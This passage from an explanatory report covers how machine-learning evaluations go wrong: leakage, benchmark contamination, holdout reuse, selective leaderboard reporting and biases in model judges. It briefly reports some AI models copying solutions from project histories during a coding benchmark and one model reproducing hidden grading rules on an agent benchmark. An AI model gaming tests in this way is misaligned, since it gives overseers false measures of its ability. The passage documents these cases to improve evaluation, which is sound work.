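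With 50 cases, about 100 of the 5,000 noise variables will have a correlation of at least 0.33 with the labels, positive or negative, by chance. The analyst selected these variables. The correlations persist in the held-out folds because the analyst also used those cases to select the variables. In a random set of ten cases, the selected variables had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels, when it should have been about zero.

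The analyst should instead split the data first, then choose 100 variables afresh for each fold without using the held-out cases. The average correlation in the held-out cases then falls to about zero. Searching through many variables does not bias the estimate if the search is repeated within each fold in this way. In a related simulation with 20 cases and 500 noise variables, the classifier used only the best variable, chosen again in each fold. Its cross-validated error averaged about 50%, as it should, although the results for individual datasets varied widely.

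### Kinds of leakage

The analyst's mistake is a form of leakage, in which a model is built with information that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight kinds of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

| Kind of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers report accuracy on the training data |
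| Preparing training and test data together | They fill in missing values before splitting |
| Selecting variables on all the data | They pick the best 100 of 5,000 variables before splitting |
| Duplicates | Copies of the same record fall on both sides of the split |
| Illegitimate variables | A model predicts high blood pressure from the patient's use of drugs that treat it |
| Training on the future | Some test cases are older than the training cases |
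| Related training and test cases | Tissue images from one patient are in both sets |
| Biased choice of test cases | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the last kind stretches the usual meaning of leakage, because no information about the test cases has reached the model. They include it because, like the other kinds, it comes from misleading correlations and makes performance look too good. By their definition, the COVID-19 result in the first section was a case of leakage. Contamination of language models, covered in the next section, resembles the duplicates in the table, except that an outside evaluator usually cannot inspect the training data.

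Correcting for class imbalance before splitting the data can leak test data into training, and the effect on results can vary greatly with the method used. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) tested ways of predicting which of 7,043 telephone customers would leave. Because fewer customers leave than stay, many researchers use SMOTE, which creates artificial members of the smaller class by blending similar real ones. Applying SMOTE before the split raised the F-score for departing customers by 13.1 percentage points, averaged over ten types of classifier. About 36% of the artificial training cases were blends that involved test cases. Another remedy, giving errors on the smaller class more weight, caused no comparable inflation even when Roy applied it before the split.

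Kapoor and Narayanan also collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024.

These totals are a lower bound on the number of affected papers and do not measure how common leakage is. Most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The total also depends on which fields have been reviewed. A single review of legal research found problems in 91% of the papers it examined and supplied 156 of the 648 papers, while a review of brain imaging found problems in 15%.

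### The re-analysis of civil war prediction

To see whether leakage changes conclusions, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting where and when civil wars will break out. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models, such as random forests (which average many decision trees), far outperformed logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method.

Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers, of which twelve predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared complete code and data. They found errors in four of the twelve, the same four that claimed complex models were better than simpler ones. One paper filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two misused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and one used variables that were proxies for the outcome.

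After the errors were corrected, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in ROC-AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but the complex ones gained more from it. The errors were in the code and data, so a reader could not have found them from the text of the papers.

Nine of the twelve papers also compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One had only 11 outbreaks of civil war in its test data. Its reported score of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and its model was not significantly better than the alternatives.

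Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a "model info sheet" with answers to 21 questions about the split, the variables and the choice of test cases. According to their own trial, the sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers. However, the answers can be wrong, and nobody can verify them without the code and data.

### Two measurements of which leakage matters

Roth measured how much each kind of leakage inflates results, using 2,047 public tabular datasets for binary classification, with a median size of about 1,900 rows. For most experiments, Roth ran a correct procedure and one with a single deliberate mistake on the same folds, then compared their ROC-AUC. Roth used the results to sort leakage into four classes.

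| Class | Typical mistake | Average change in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Calculating the scale of each variable from all the data | Almost always within 0.005 of zero |
| Selection | Using the test set to choose a model, a random seed or when to stop training | +0.008 to +0.045 |
| Memorisation | Training on copies of test cases, or duplicating rare cases before the split | +0.001 to +0.073 |
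| Boundary | Splitting at random when the model will face later times or new groups | +0.023 for time; +0.01 for groups, from one dataset |

In one experiment on selection, the faulty procedure scored ten versions of a model on the test set and reported the best, while the correct procedure picked a version at random. The average difference of 0.040 therefore combines luck with the real benefit of choosing a better model. A better measure of inflation would compare the best-scoring version's test score with its score on fresh data.

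Roth attributes about 90% of the difference to luck at the median dataset size. For this estimate, Roth treats the gain from reporting the best of ten random seeds as pure luck, since a seed only fixes a program's random choices. But Roth gives two values for that gain, 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another. On the lower value, luck would explain less than half of the difference. The faulty procedure also scored 0.021 lower than the correct one on average when it tried only one version and had nothing to choose from. Roth attributes this to noise, but a gap that consistent over 2,047 datasets suggests the procedures differed in some other way too.

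In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran a smaller but more tightly controlled benchmark. Sharma tested five mistakes on six public and two artificial datasets, with three types of model and five random splits. This gave 600 comparisons between a faulty run and a correct run on the same split. One mistake involved target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. If the developer calculates that average before splitting the data, it includes the outcomes of test cases. The table compares the two studies in points, where one point is 0.01 of ROC-AUC.

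| Mistake | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling variables on all the data | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | −0.1 | Not measured separately |
| Target encoding on all the data | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Selecting variables on all the data | +1.9 | +0.1 with few variables, +1.8 with many |
| Copies of test cases in the training data | +1.5 | +1.3 to +2.6 |

The studies agree closely. Preparing the data without using the outcome had almost no effect on average, while mistakes that used test outcomes or repeated test cases added a point or more. The one apparent exception is variable selection, where Roth found a tiny effect on ordinary datasets. Sharma, however, had added at least 150 noise variables to every dataset. The fair comparison is therefore with Roth's datasets that had many variables for their number of rows, where the two results match. Roth concludes that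 textbooks emphasise scaling too much and selection too little.

### Whether the averages can reassure anyone

An average effect of only a point or two does not justify dismissing a leak, because the effect varies so much between datasets. In Sharma's benchmark, target encoding added 9.8 points on a survey about extramarital affairs but almost nothing on a wine dataset, where the correct score was already 0.997 and had little room to rise. The effect also depended on how many rows shared a category. It averaged 5.9 points with about two rows per category and 0.6 with fifty, because a single test outcome counts for much less in the average of a larger category. Copies of test cases raised the score of random forests by 2.6 points and that of logistic regression by 0.7.

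The number of cases also matters. When Roth cut datasets to 50 rows, duplicating rare cases before the split added 0.247 to the ROC-AUC, compared with 0.069 at 2,000 rows. In the teaching simulation, which had 100 times as many variables as cases, a useless classifier looked nearly perfect. Studies of gene activity can have a similar ratio of variables to cases, and neither benchmark's average describes them.

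The harm from filling gaps incorrectly can depend on the method used. Filling gaps had no noticeable effect in Sharma's benchmark, but three of the four faulty papers on civil war had errors involving filled-in values. Sharma filled each gap with the median of its column, which reveals almost nothing about any single test case. Methods that fill gaps from similar cases, or from the outcome itself, can reveal far more.

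Both benchmarks also leave out many of the kinds of data that evaluators worry about. Sharma had no data grouped by person or ordered in time. Roth had 14 datasets with genuine timestamps but only one grouped dataset, because most public datasets have had their identity columns removed. Neither study tested images or text, so they provide little evidence about the drone system or language models.

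Finally, readers most want to check papers with striking results, and these are more likely than typical papers to contain leakage because leakage makes results look more impressive. The civil war papers fit this pattern. The averages can help an evaluator decide what to check first, such as any step that used outcomes before the split. But finding out how a leak affected a particular result requires correcting it and rerunning the analysis on the same data.

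## Preventing exposure and repeated use of the test set

A correct split protects a test set only until people begin to use it. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can enter the training data of later models. Developers can also keep adjusting a system until its score rises, or test many versions and publish only the best result. In each case the score goes up by more than the system's ability does.

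### Writing fresh questions to detect contamination

Contamination is the leakage of test questions, or close copies of them, into a model's training data. Outsiders can look for it by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the model does worse on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

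A lower score on new questions is evidence of contamination only if they are no harder than the old ones. To build GSM1k, a new set of problems comparable to those in GSM8K, annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. The team discarded any problem that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality audit, then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

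Other models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. A score of 80% on 1,205 questions has a standard error of 1.2 points, so chance could explain a fall of 2 points but not 8. The stronger evidence is that nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new set. Accuracy also tended to fall further for models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text (rank correlation of about 0.6).

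The leading models of the time showed little or no drop in score. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang, Da and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. A model could also be contaminated and still have real ability. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

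### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination more directly in four base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions). The researchers gave each model a few solved questions and one unsolved one, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test, and one output copied a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer, and none of this text was in the prompt.

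By this rule, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9%. The researchers recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

Complete recitation is strong evidence of exposure, but the adjusted score is too low to serve as an estimate of ability, because ERNIE might have solved some of the recited questions without having seen them before. As a rough check, readers can use the published figures to divide the adjusted score by the share of questions that ERNIE did not recite, which gives its accuracy on those questions.

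| Benchmark | Recited by ERNIE | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on questions not recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | About 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it did not recite. Either it could have answered most of the recited questions without having seen them, or it had also trained on the other questions but failed to recite them. The original scores are therefore unreliable, but these figures are not enough to work out what ERNIE would have scored without exposure.

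The paper also tested models that work as agents. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, but only 68.0% of versions with altered requirements or starting code. The altered tasks may simply be harder. The GSM1k team tested for such a difference between its own two problem sets by having people solve both.

Another experiment used Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark whose grading tests are hidden from the model. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a four-part harmony exercise, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task never mentions them. Music textbooks print such ranges, so this example alone could be a coincidence. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor.

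### SWE-bench Verified: exposure and faulty grading

A benchmark can suffer from both contamination and faulty grading, but each problem requires separate evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software-repair tasks it had selected with engineers' help in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives both problems as reasons.

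To check the grading, engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description did not specify, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for its model, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions fail on all of these, a system with no prior exposure to the answers could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

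OpenAI tested for exposure by having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. This is good evidence that the models had seen some tasks in training, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this exposure added to their scores.

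Faulty tests lower scores and exposure raises them, but the two effects do not simply cancel out, because faulty tests give contaminated models an advantage. A model that has memorised the original fix has also memorised the details that the tests require but the task description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that appears in the software's later release notes but that the task description did not explicitly require.

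OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found less contamination in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice in July 2026, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories during the test, and filtering training data would not prevent this form of exposure.

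### Why repeated queries break the guarantee

A test score is an unbiased estimate if nothing about the system depends on the test cases. If a developer fixes a list of 1,000 systems in advance and tests them all, a standard correction for multiple comparisons can account for how much luck may have inflated the best score. That correction fails if the developer designs each new system after seeing earlier scores, because every score gives a little information about the particular test cases, and the developer can combine this information across scores.

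*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 variables of pure noise. The training set had 10,000 cases, and the holdout (data kept aside for testing) had another 10,000. By chance, a variable's correlation with the outcome is typically about 0.01 in either direction. As a seemingly sensible way to confirm the training result, the simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size in each.

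About 500 of the 10,000 variables can be expected to pass. The analyst then built a classifier that combined votes based on 500 variables. Its true accuracy was 50%, but it scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout.

The excess came from adding up many tiny errors. Among variables that pass, the average correlation in the holdout is about 0.015. Combining 500 of them multiplies this by √500, or about 22, so the total vote is shifted 0.34 standard deviations towards the right answer. A normally distributed vote with that shift is correct 63% of the time.

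Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. For each quantity the analyst asks about, such as a correlation or an accuracy, it works as follows:

1. It compares the average in the training set with the average in the holdout.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, which was about 0.04 in the experiment, it returns the training figure.
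3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The threshold also varies slightly at random, so the analyst learns very little about any single holdout case, a property called differential privacy. In the experiment, Thresholdout kept the noise classifier's accuracy on the holdout close to 50%.

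The theory allows an enormous number of queries if few of them reveal overfitting, but its guarantee requires a lot of data. By the paper's theorem, answering 1,000 queries to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, with at most ten of them revealing overfitting, would take about 69 million holdout cases. The experiment worked with far fewer because it used looser settings that the proof does not cover.

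Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied a similar idea to machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a team a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best. Participants can get around this by entering under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

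### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built the new test set described earlier. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. Later papers often cite this drop as evidence of overfitting to the old test set, and Zhang, Da and colleagues call the work a "celebrated study on overfitting".

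Recht's team considered that explanation unlikely. If later models had gained mainly by adapting to the old images, their lead over earlier models would have shrunk on the new ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that the lead grew slightly, with each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponding to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. The team acknowledges that this comparison would miss overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on the new set by about the same number of points.

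Recht's team suspected that the new images were slightly harder than the originals. For both test sets, paid workers had judged whether each image showed the object in its label, and the share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. When the team chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old set, average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test. When they instead chose the images with the highest frequencies, it was 2.1 points higher.

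This left open why accuracy fell so far when the frequencies matched. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies contained a lot of chance error. The candidates for the new set came from the photo site Flickr and were generally less clear than the images selected for ImageNet. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be an overestimate for a new image than for an ImageNet image.

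Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins from two piles, one of two-headed coins and one of fair coins. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one in 1,000 fair coins will land heads every time. These fair coins have the same results as the two-headed coins, but on later flips they will land heads only about half the time.

The team had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the original measurements had been slightly higher for the new images. After correcting for this, the team estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall remained unexplained, with a margin of error of 1.5. Overfitting may explain some of that remainder, but not most of the original fall.

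The ImageNet result is reassuring about years of tuning against public scores, at least for image classifiers. It is less informative about contamination, because developers did not normally train those classifiers on the test images.

### Reporting the best of many tries

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes the highest score. If each score has an independent chance error that follows a bell curve, each error has about a 97.4% chance of being below 1.95 standard errors. The chance that all 27 errors are below that level is 0.974 to the power of 27, or about one half. The highest score therefore has about an even chance of being more than 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is 2.0 standard errors too high.

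Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could privately test many model variants there and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. They counted 43 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks.

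To show how much scores vary by chance, the team submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either side of each rating, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. The table applies the arithmetic above to scores with that standard error.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In rating points |
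|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity. It also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap. That is correct, and a difference of 17 points is unremarkable, but selective reporting can produce a misleading score from ordinary chance variation alone.

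The larger dispute is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that such gains depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, and that this spread had been chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points, so the arithmetic above gives an excess of about 14 points for the best of 50, much closer to LMArena's estimate than to either simulated gain.

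LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model. This is a fair point when the variants differ in quality, because part of the winner's lead is then a real improvement and only the part due to luck is bias.

According to LMArena, that bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. This takes time if the rating combines old and new votes. With 3,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 after it, about 60% of the bias would remain. Using only the new votes would remove it. LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

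LMArena had first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this insufficient, because the policy still encourages companies to submit dozens of models and hide the scores of those they don't release.

Private testing can also provide data for tuning. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. When the team made Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning examples, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena notes that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by a language model, so the gain might not appear in people's votes. Several of Singh's co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so both sides had an interest in the dispute.

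### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main protection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test | Exposure | Outsiders cannot check the questions or the grading |
| Fresh questions | Exposure, and tuning to the old questions | Writing them and showing that they are equally hard |
| Query limits | Tuning | Developers get less feedback and may evade the limit with extra accounts |
| Registering all runs | Selective reporting | Developers must disclose work on unreleased systems |

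NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme of hidden tests, in July. Data owners supply unpublished datasets, and developers volunteer models for testing on them. The first results cover one model on three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes these as controlling tiny semiconductor devices called quantum dots (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials) and recognising public-safety events in images (3,000 trials). The programme will need many more tests before it can support broad conclusions, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results may not carry over to new data and tasks.

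Keeping test tasks secret prevents outsiders from finding faults like those reported in coding benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's audit that found 15% to 24% of that benchmark's tasks unsolvable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, roughly a third of the benchmark. Earlier audits and public reports had already identified about half of them.

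Hiding the questions does not fully prevent exposure. To test commercial models, the GSM1k team had to send its questions to the companies' servers and trust them not to train on the data. The team promised to publish GSM1k when three independently developed open models reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. Delayed release eventually lets the public examine the questions, but too late to correct decisions already based on the scores.

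Benchmark developers can make test questions public if they keep replacing them with new ones. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites LiveBench, which adds new problems every month. Scores from different months come from different questions, so a fair comparison requires testing the models on the same batch. Writing good questions also takes a lot of work, and the GSM1k team discarded 43% of its problems. A language model can reduce this work by generating the questions. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), three leading models were much less able to guess hidden parts of generated questions than of existing ones. That suggests less memorisation, but it does not show that the new questions are correct or equally hard.

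To limit selective reporting, Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score permanently and cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time. If a developer tests only three variants in total, the expected excess is 0.85 standard errors, compared with 2.0 for 27 variants. Publishing every score leaves the excess in place but lets readers see how many variants the developer tested. Medical researchers register trials in advance for a similar reason.

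Registration works poorly for a public benchmark, because a developer can test many variants in-house and submit only the best one. It works better with hidden tests, where every run has to go through the organiser. NIST says it will post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them.

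## Comparing two systems: randomisation, pairing, blinding and sample size

Most evaluators want to know which of two systems is better. Even on a test that neither system has seen, one can score higher because of its prompt, tools or grader rather than its model. To draw a conclusion about the models, the evaluator has to plan how to handle the prompt, tools and grader.

### What can differ besides the model

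An evaluator can hold a condition fixed, randomise it, vary it deliberately to measure its effect, or block on it, which means comparing the models within groups of cases that share the condition.

| Condition | Usual treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, attempts and computing budget | Hold fixed | Both models get the same search tool, one attempt and the same time limit |
| Question | Block | Both models answer every question |
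| Date and server load | Block and randomise | Both models answer a question within the same hour, and a coin toss decides which goes first |
| Grader | Block and randomise | One grader marks both answers to a question and sees them in random order |
| Prompt | Vary | Each model runs with each of four prompts |

Blocking also comes from farm trials, where experimenters compared fertilisers on neighbouring plots so that differences between fields would not affect the result. A question makes a good block because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

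The date matters because a company may update its model during the test. If one model runs on Monday and the other on Friday, the evaluator cannot tell a difference between the models from the effect of an update to the shared tools or grader. The choice of grader can matter even more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that switching the judge model changed the leniency of the grading by up to 56.1 percentage points, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

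Holding a condition fixed can be unfair. A shared prompt may suit the model it was first written for, and a shared limit on output length penalises a model that reasons at greater length. The city from the earlier examples should test the assistants as delivered if it will use them that way. If it plans to tune whichever one it buys, it should spend equal effort tuning each on validation questions before comparing them.

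### Factorial designs

In a factorial design, the evaluator tests combinations of conditions. Suppose model A solves 74% of tasks with one prompt and 66% with another, while model B solves 70% with either. Testing only the first prompt would favour A by 4 points, and testing only the second would favour B by 4. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found large interactions. Each model answered every question directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in extra steps. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. But on questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it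 lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. An evaluator who generalised from one of these models to the other would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

When two conditions each have two settings, estimating their interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes four times as many cases, because the interaction is a difference between two differences. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, note that an experiment varying many features at once would need a large sample for this reason.

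A fractional factorial design saves money by testing only some of the possible combinations of changes. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the way developers build a language model, which can be switched on or off in 32 combinations. The researchers trained a balanced selection of 16, each with two random seeds. The largest gains mostly added up when the researchers combined the changes.

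Leaving out combinations causes aliasing, which means researchers cannot separate certain effects using the data. In a common design of this size, they switch on the fifth change when an even number of the other four are on, and leave it off otherwise. The effect of the fifth change then looks exactly like a joint effect of the other four, and the interaction between any two changes looks like a joint effect of the remaining three. The results are easy to interpret only if the joint effects of three or four changes are small.

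### Blinding the graders

A grader who knows which model wrote an answer may let the model's reputation influence the grade. To blind the graders, the evaluator replaces model names with random codes, removes anything else that identifies the model, and withholds the key until grading is over.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether model names affect automatic graders. They labelled the worse of two answers with the name of a famous model and the better one with the name of an old, weak model. Their criterion for bias was a clear effect on at least 5 in 100 verdicts beyond chance. None of five language models from 2026 met it, but three of eight typed decision models did, which are cheaper graders that return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text.

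Blinding takes little effort, so it is still worth using with the newer judges despite these results. It is unnecessary only where a program compares the answer with a key, as it did for 80.7% of the answers in Gringras's study. For the rest, Gringras removed traces of the scaffold and the model before the judge saw the answers. A grader may still recognise a model by its phrasing or layout, which are hard to disguise. Evaluators can ask human graders to guess which model wrote each answer and report how often they guess correctly.

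### Position bias

Graders who compare two answers may favour one because of its position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% gap in favour of the second response among human annotators. The researchers could not tell whether the annotators preferred the second position or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. Randomising the order would have ruled out a systematic difference in model strength between the two positions.

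Language models can have a much stronger position bias than people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people who ranked four answers slightly favoured those further to the right. When a language model simulated the user, it ranked the first-listed model best in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed in 7.2%.

Lukassen and colleagues measured position bias in October 2026 by showing each judge 439 pairs of answers and then swapping the order. Every prompt told the judge to ignore the order. Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the same prompt twice, so the researchers also repeated the original prompts and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. After this correction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts per 100 for the five language models from 2026, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for the older GPT-4o. All eight typed decision models were biased, with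 up to 24 changes per 100.

The improvement in language models may not hold for every judge or task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three models on pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs, and for 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and it had little overall preference for either position. Evaluators should therefore measure position bias for the judge and task they are using.

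### What random and reversed order remove

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses simple algebra to separate position from preference. The judge scores each pair from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let *q* be its preference for model X's answer and *b* its preference for whatever comes first. Then

- with X first, the score is *q* + *b*
- with X second, the score is −*q* + *b*

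Suppose a judge compares answers from systems X and Y in both orders, and positive scores favour the answer shown first. Half the difference between the X-first and X-second scores is *q*, X's advantage over Y, and half their sum is *b*, the position bias. If the judge gives +2 with X first and 0 with X second, both *q* and *b* are 1. Grading every pair in both orders removes *b* from each result but doubles the number of verdicts needed. If the judge instead grades each pair once, in random order, X gets *q* + *b* about half the time and *q* − *b* the rest, so the position bias cancels out on average but adds noise.

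The algebra works less well for strong biases, because the scale has only five points. A judge that always picks the first answer gives no information about which is better, whatever the order. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 sets of verdicts, including some by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and found that position decided a median of 40% of the items. If the order is random and a judge prefers model X on 70% of the remaining items, X wins 62% of all comparisons, because the items decided by position split evenly between the two models. Random order makes the test fair, but the gap between the models still looks smaller than it is when position bias is strong.

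Verdicts that change with the order are also less trustworthy. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs where their verdict stayed the same, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs where it changed. The lower range is close to guessing, which supports the common practice of counting changed verdicts as ties.

### Preferences for length, format and familiar style

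Reversing the order of the answers does not remove a preference for a feature of the answer itself, because that feature moves with the answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) asked five language models to judge pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points or similar formatting. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. Averaged over both orders, this score ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while position bias was at most 0.04.

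Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This suggests that the models overvalue formatting, although two people are a small sample.

Judges differ in how they treat length. In Soumik's test, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models preferred answers padded to nearly three times the length, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer, but with only 50 pairs this could be chance. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five language models from 2026 switched to the other answer often enough to count as biased. A correction that assumes every judge prefers longer answers would make these models' results worse.

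*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalysed existing data and found that judges shared a preference for text written by language models in general. It found no sign in those data that judges favoured answers written by their own model. The shared preference matters little when both competitors are language models, but it would distort a comparison between a model and a person.

An evaluator can reduce these biases by converting all answers to one format before grading, or by having people grade a random sample and using their grades to estimate a separate correction for each model, as described earlier. Telling the judge to ignore length may not be enough, since Lukassen's prompts did so and the judges still reacted to padding.

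### The unit of randomisation

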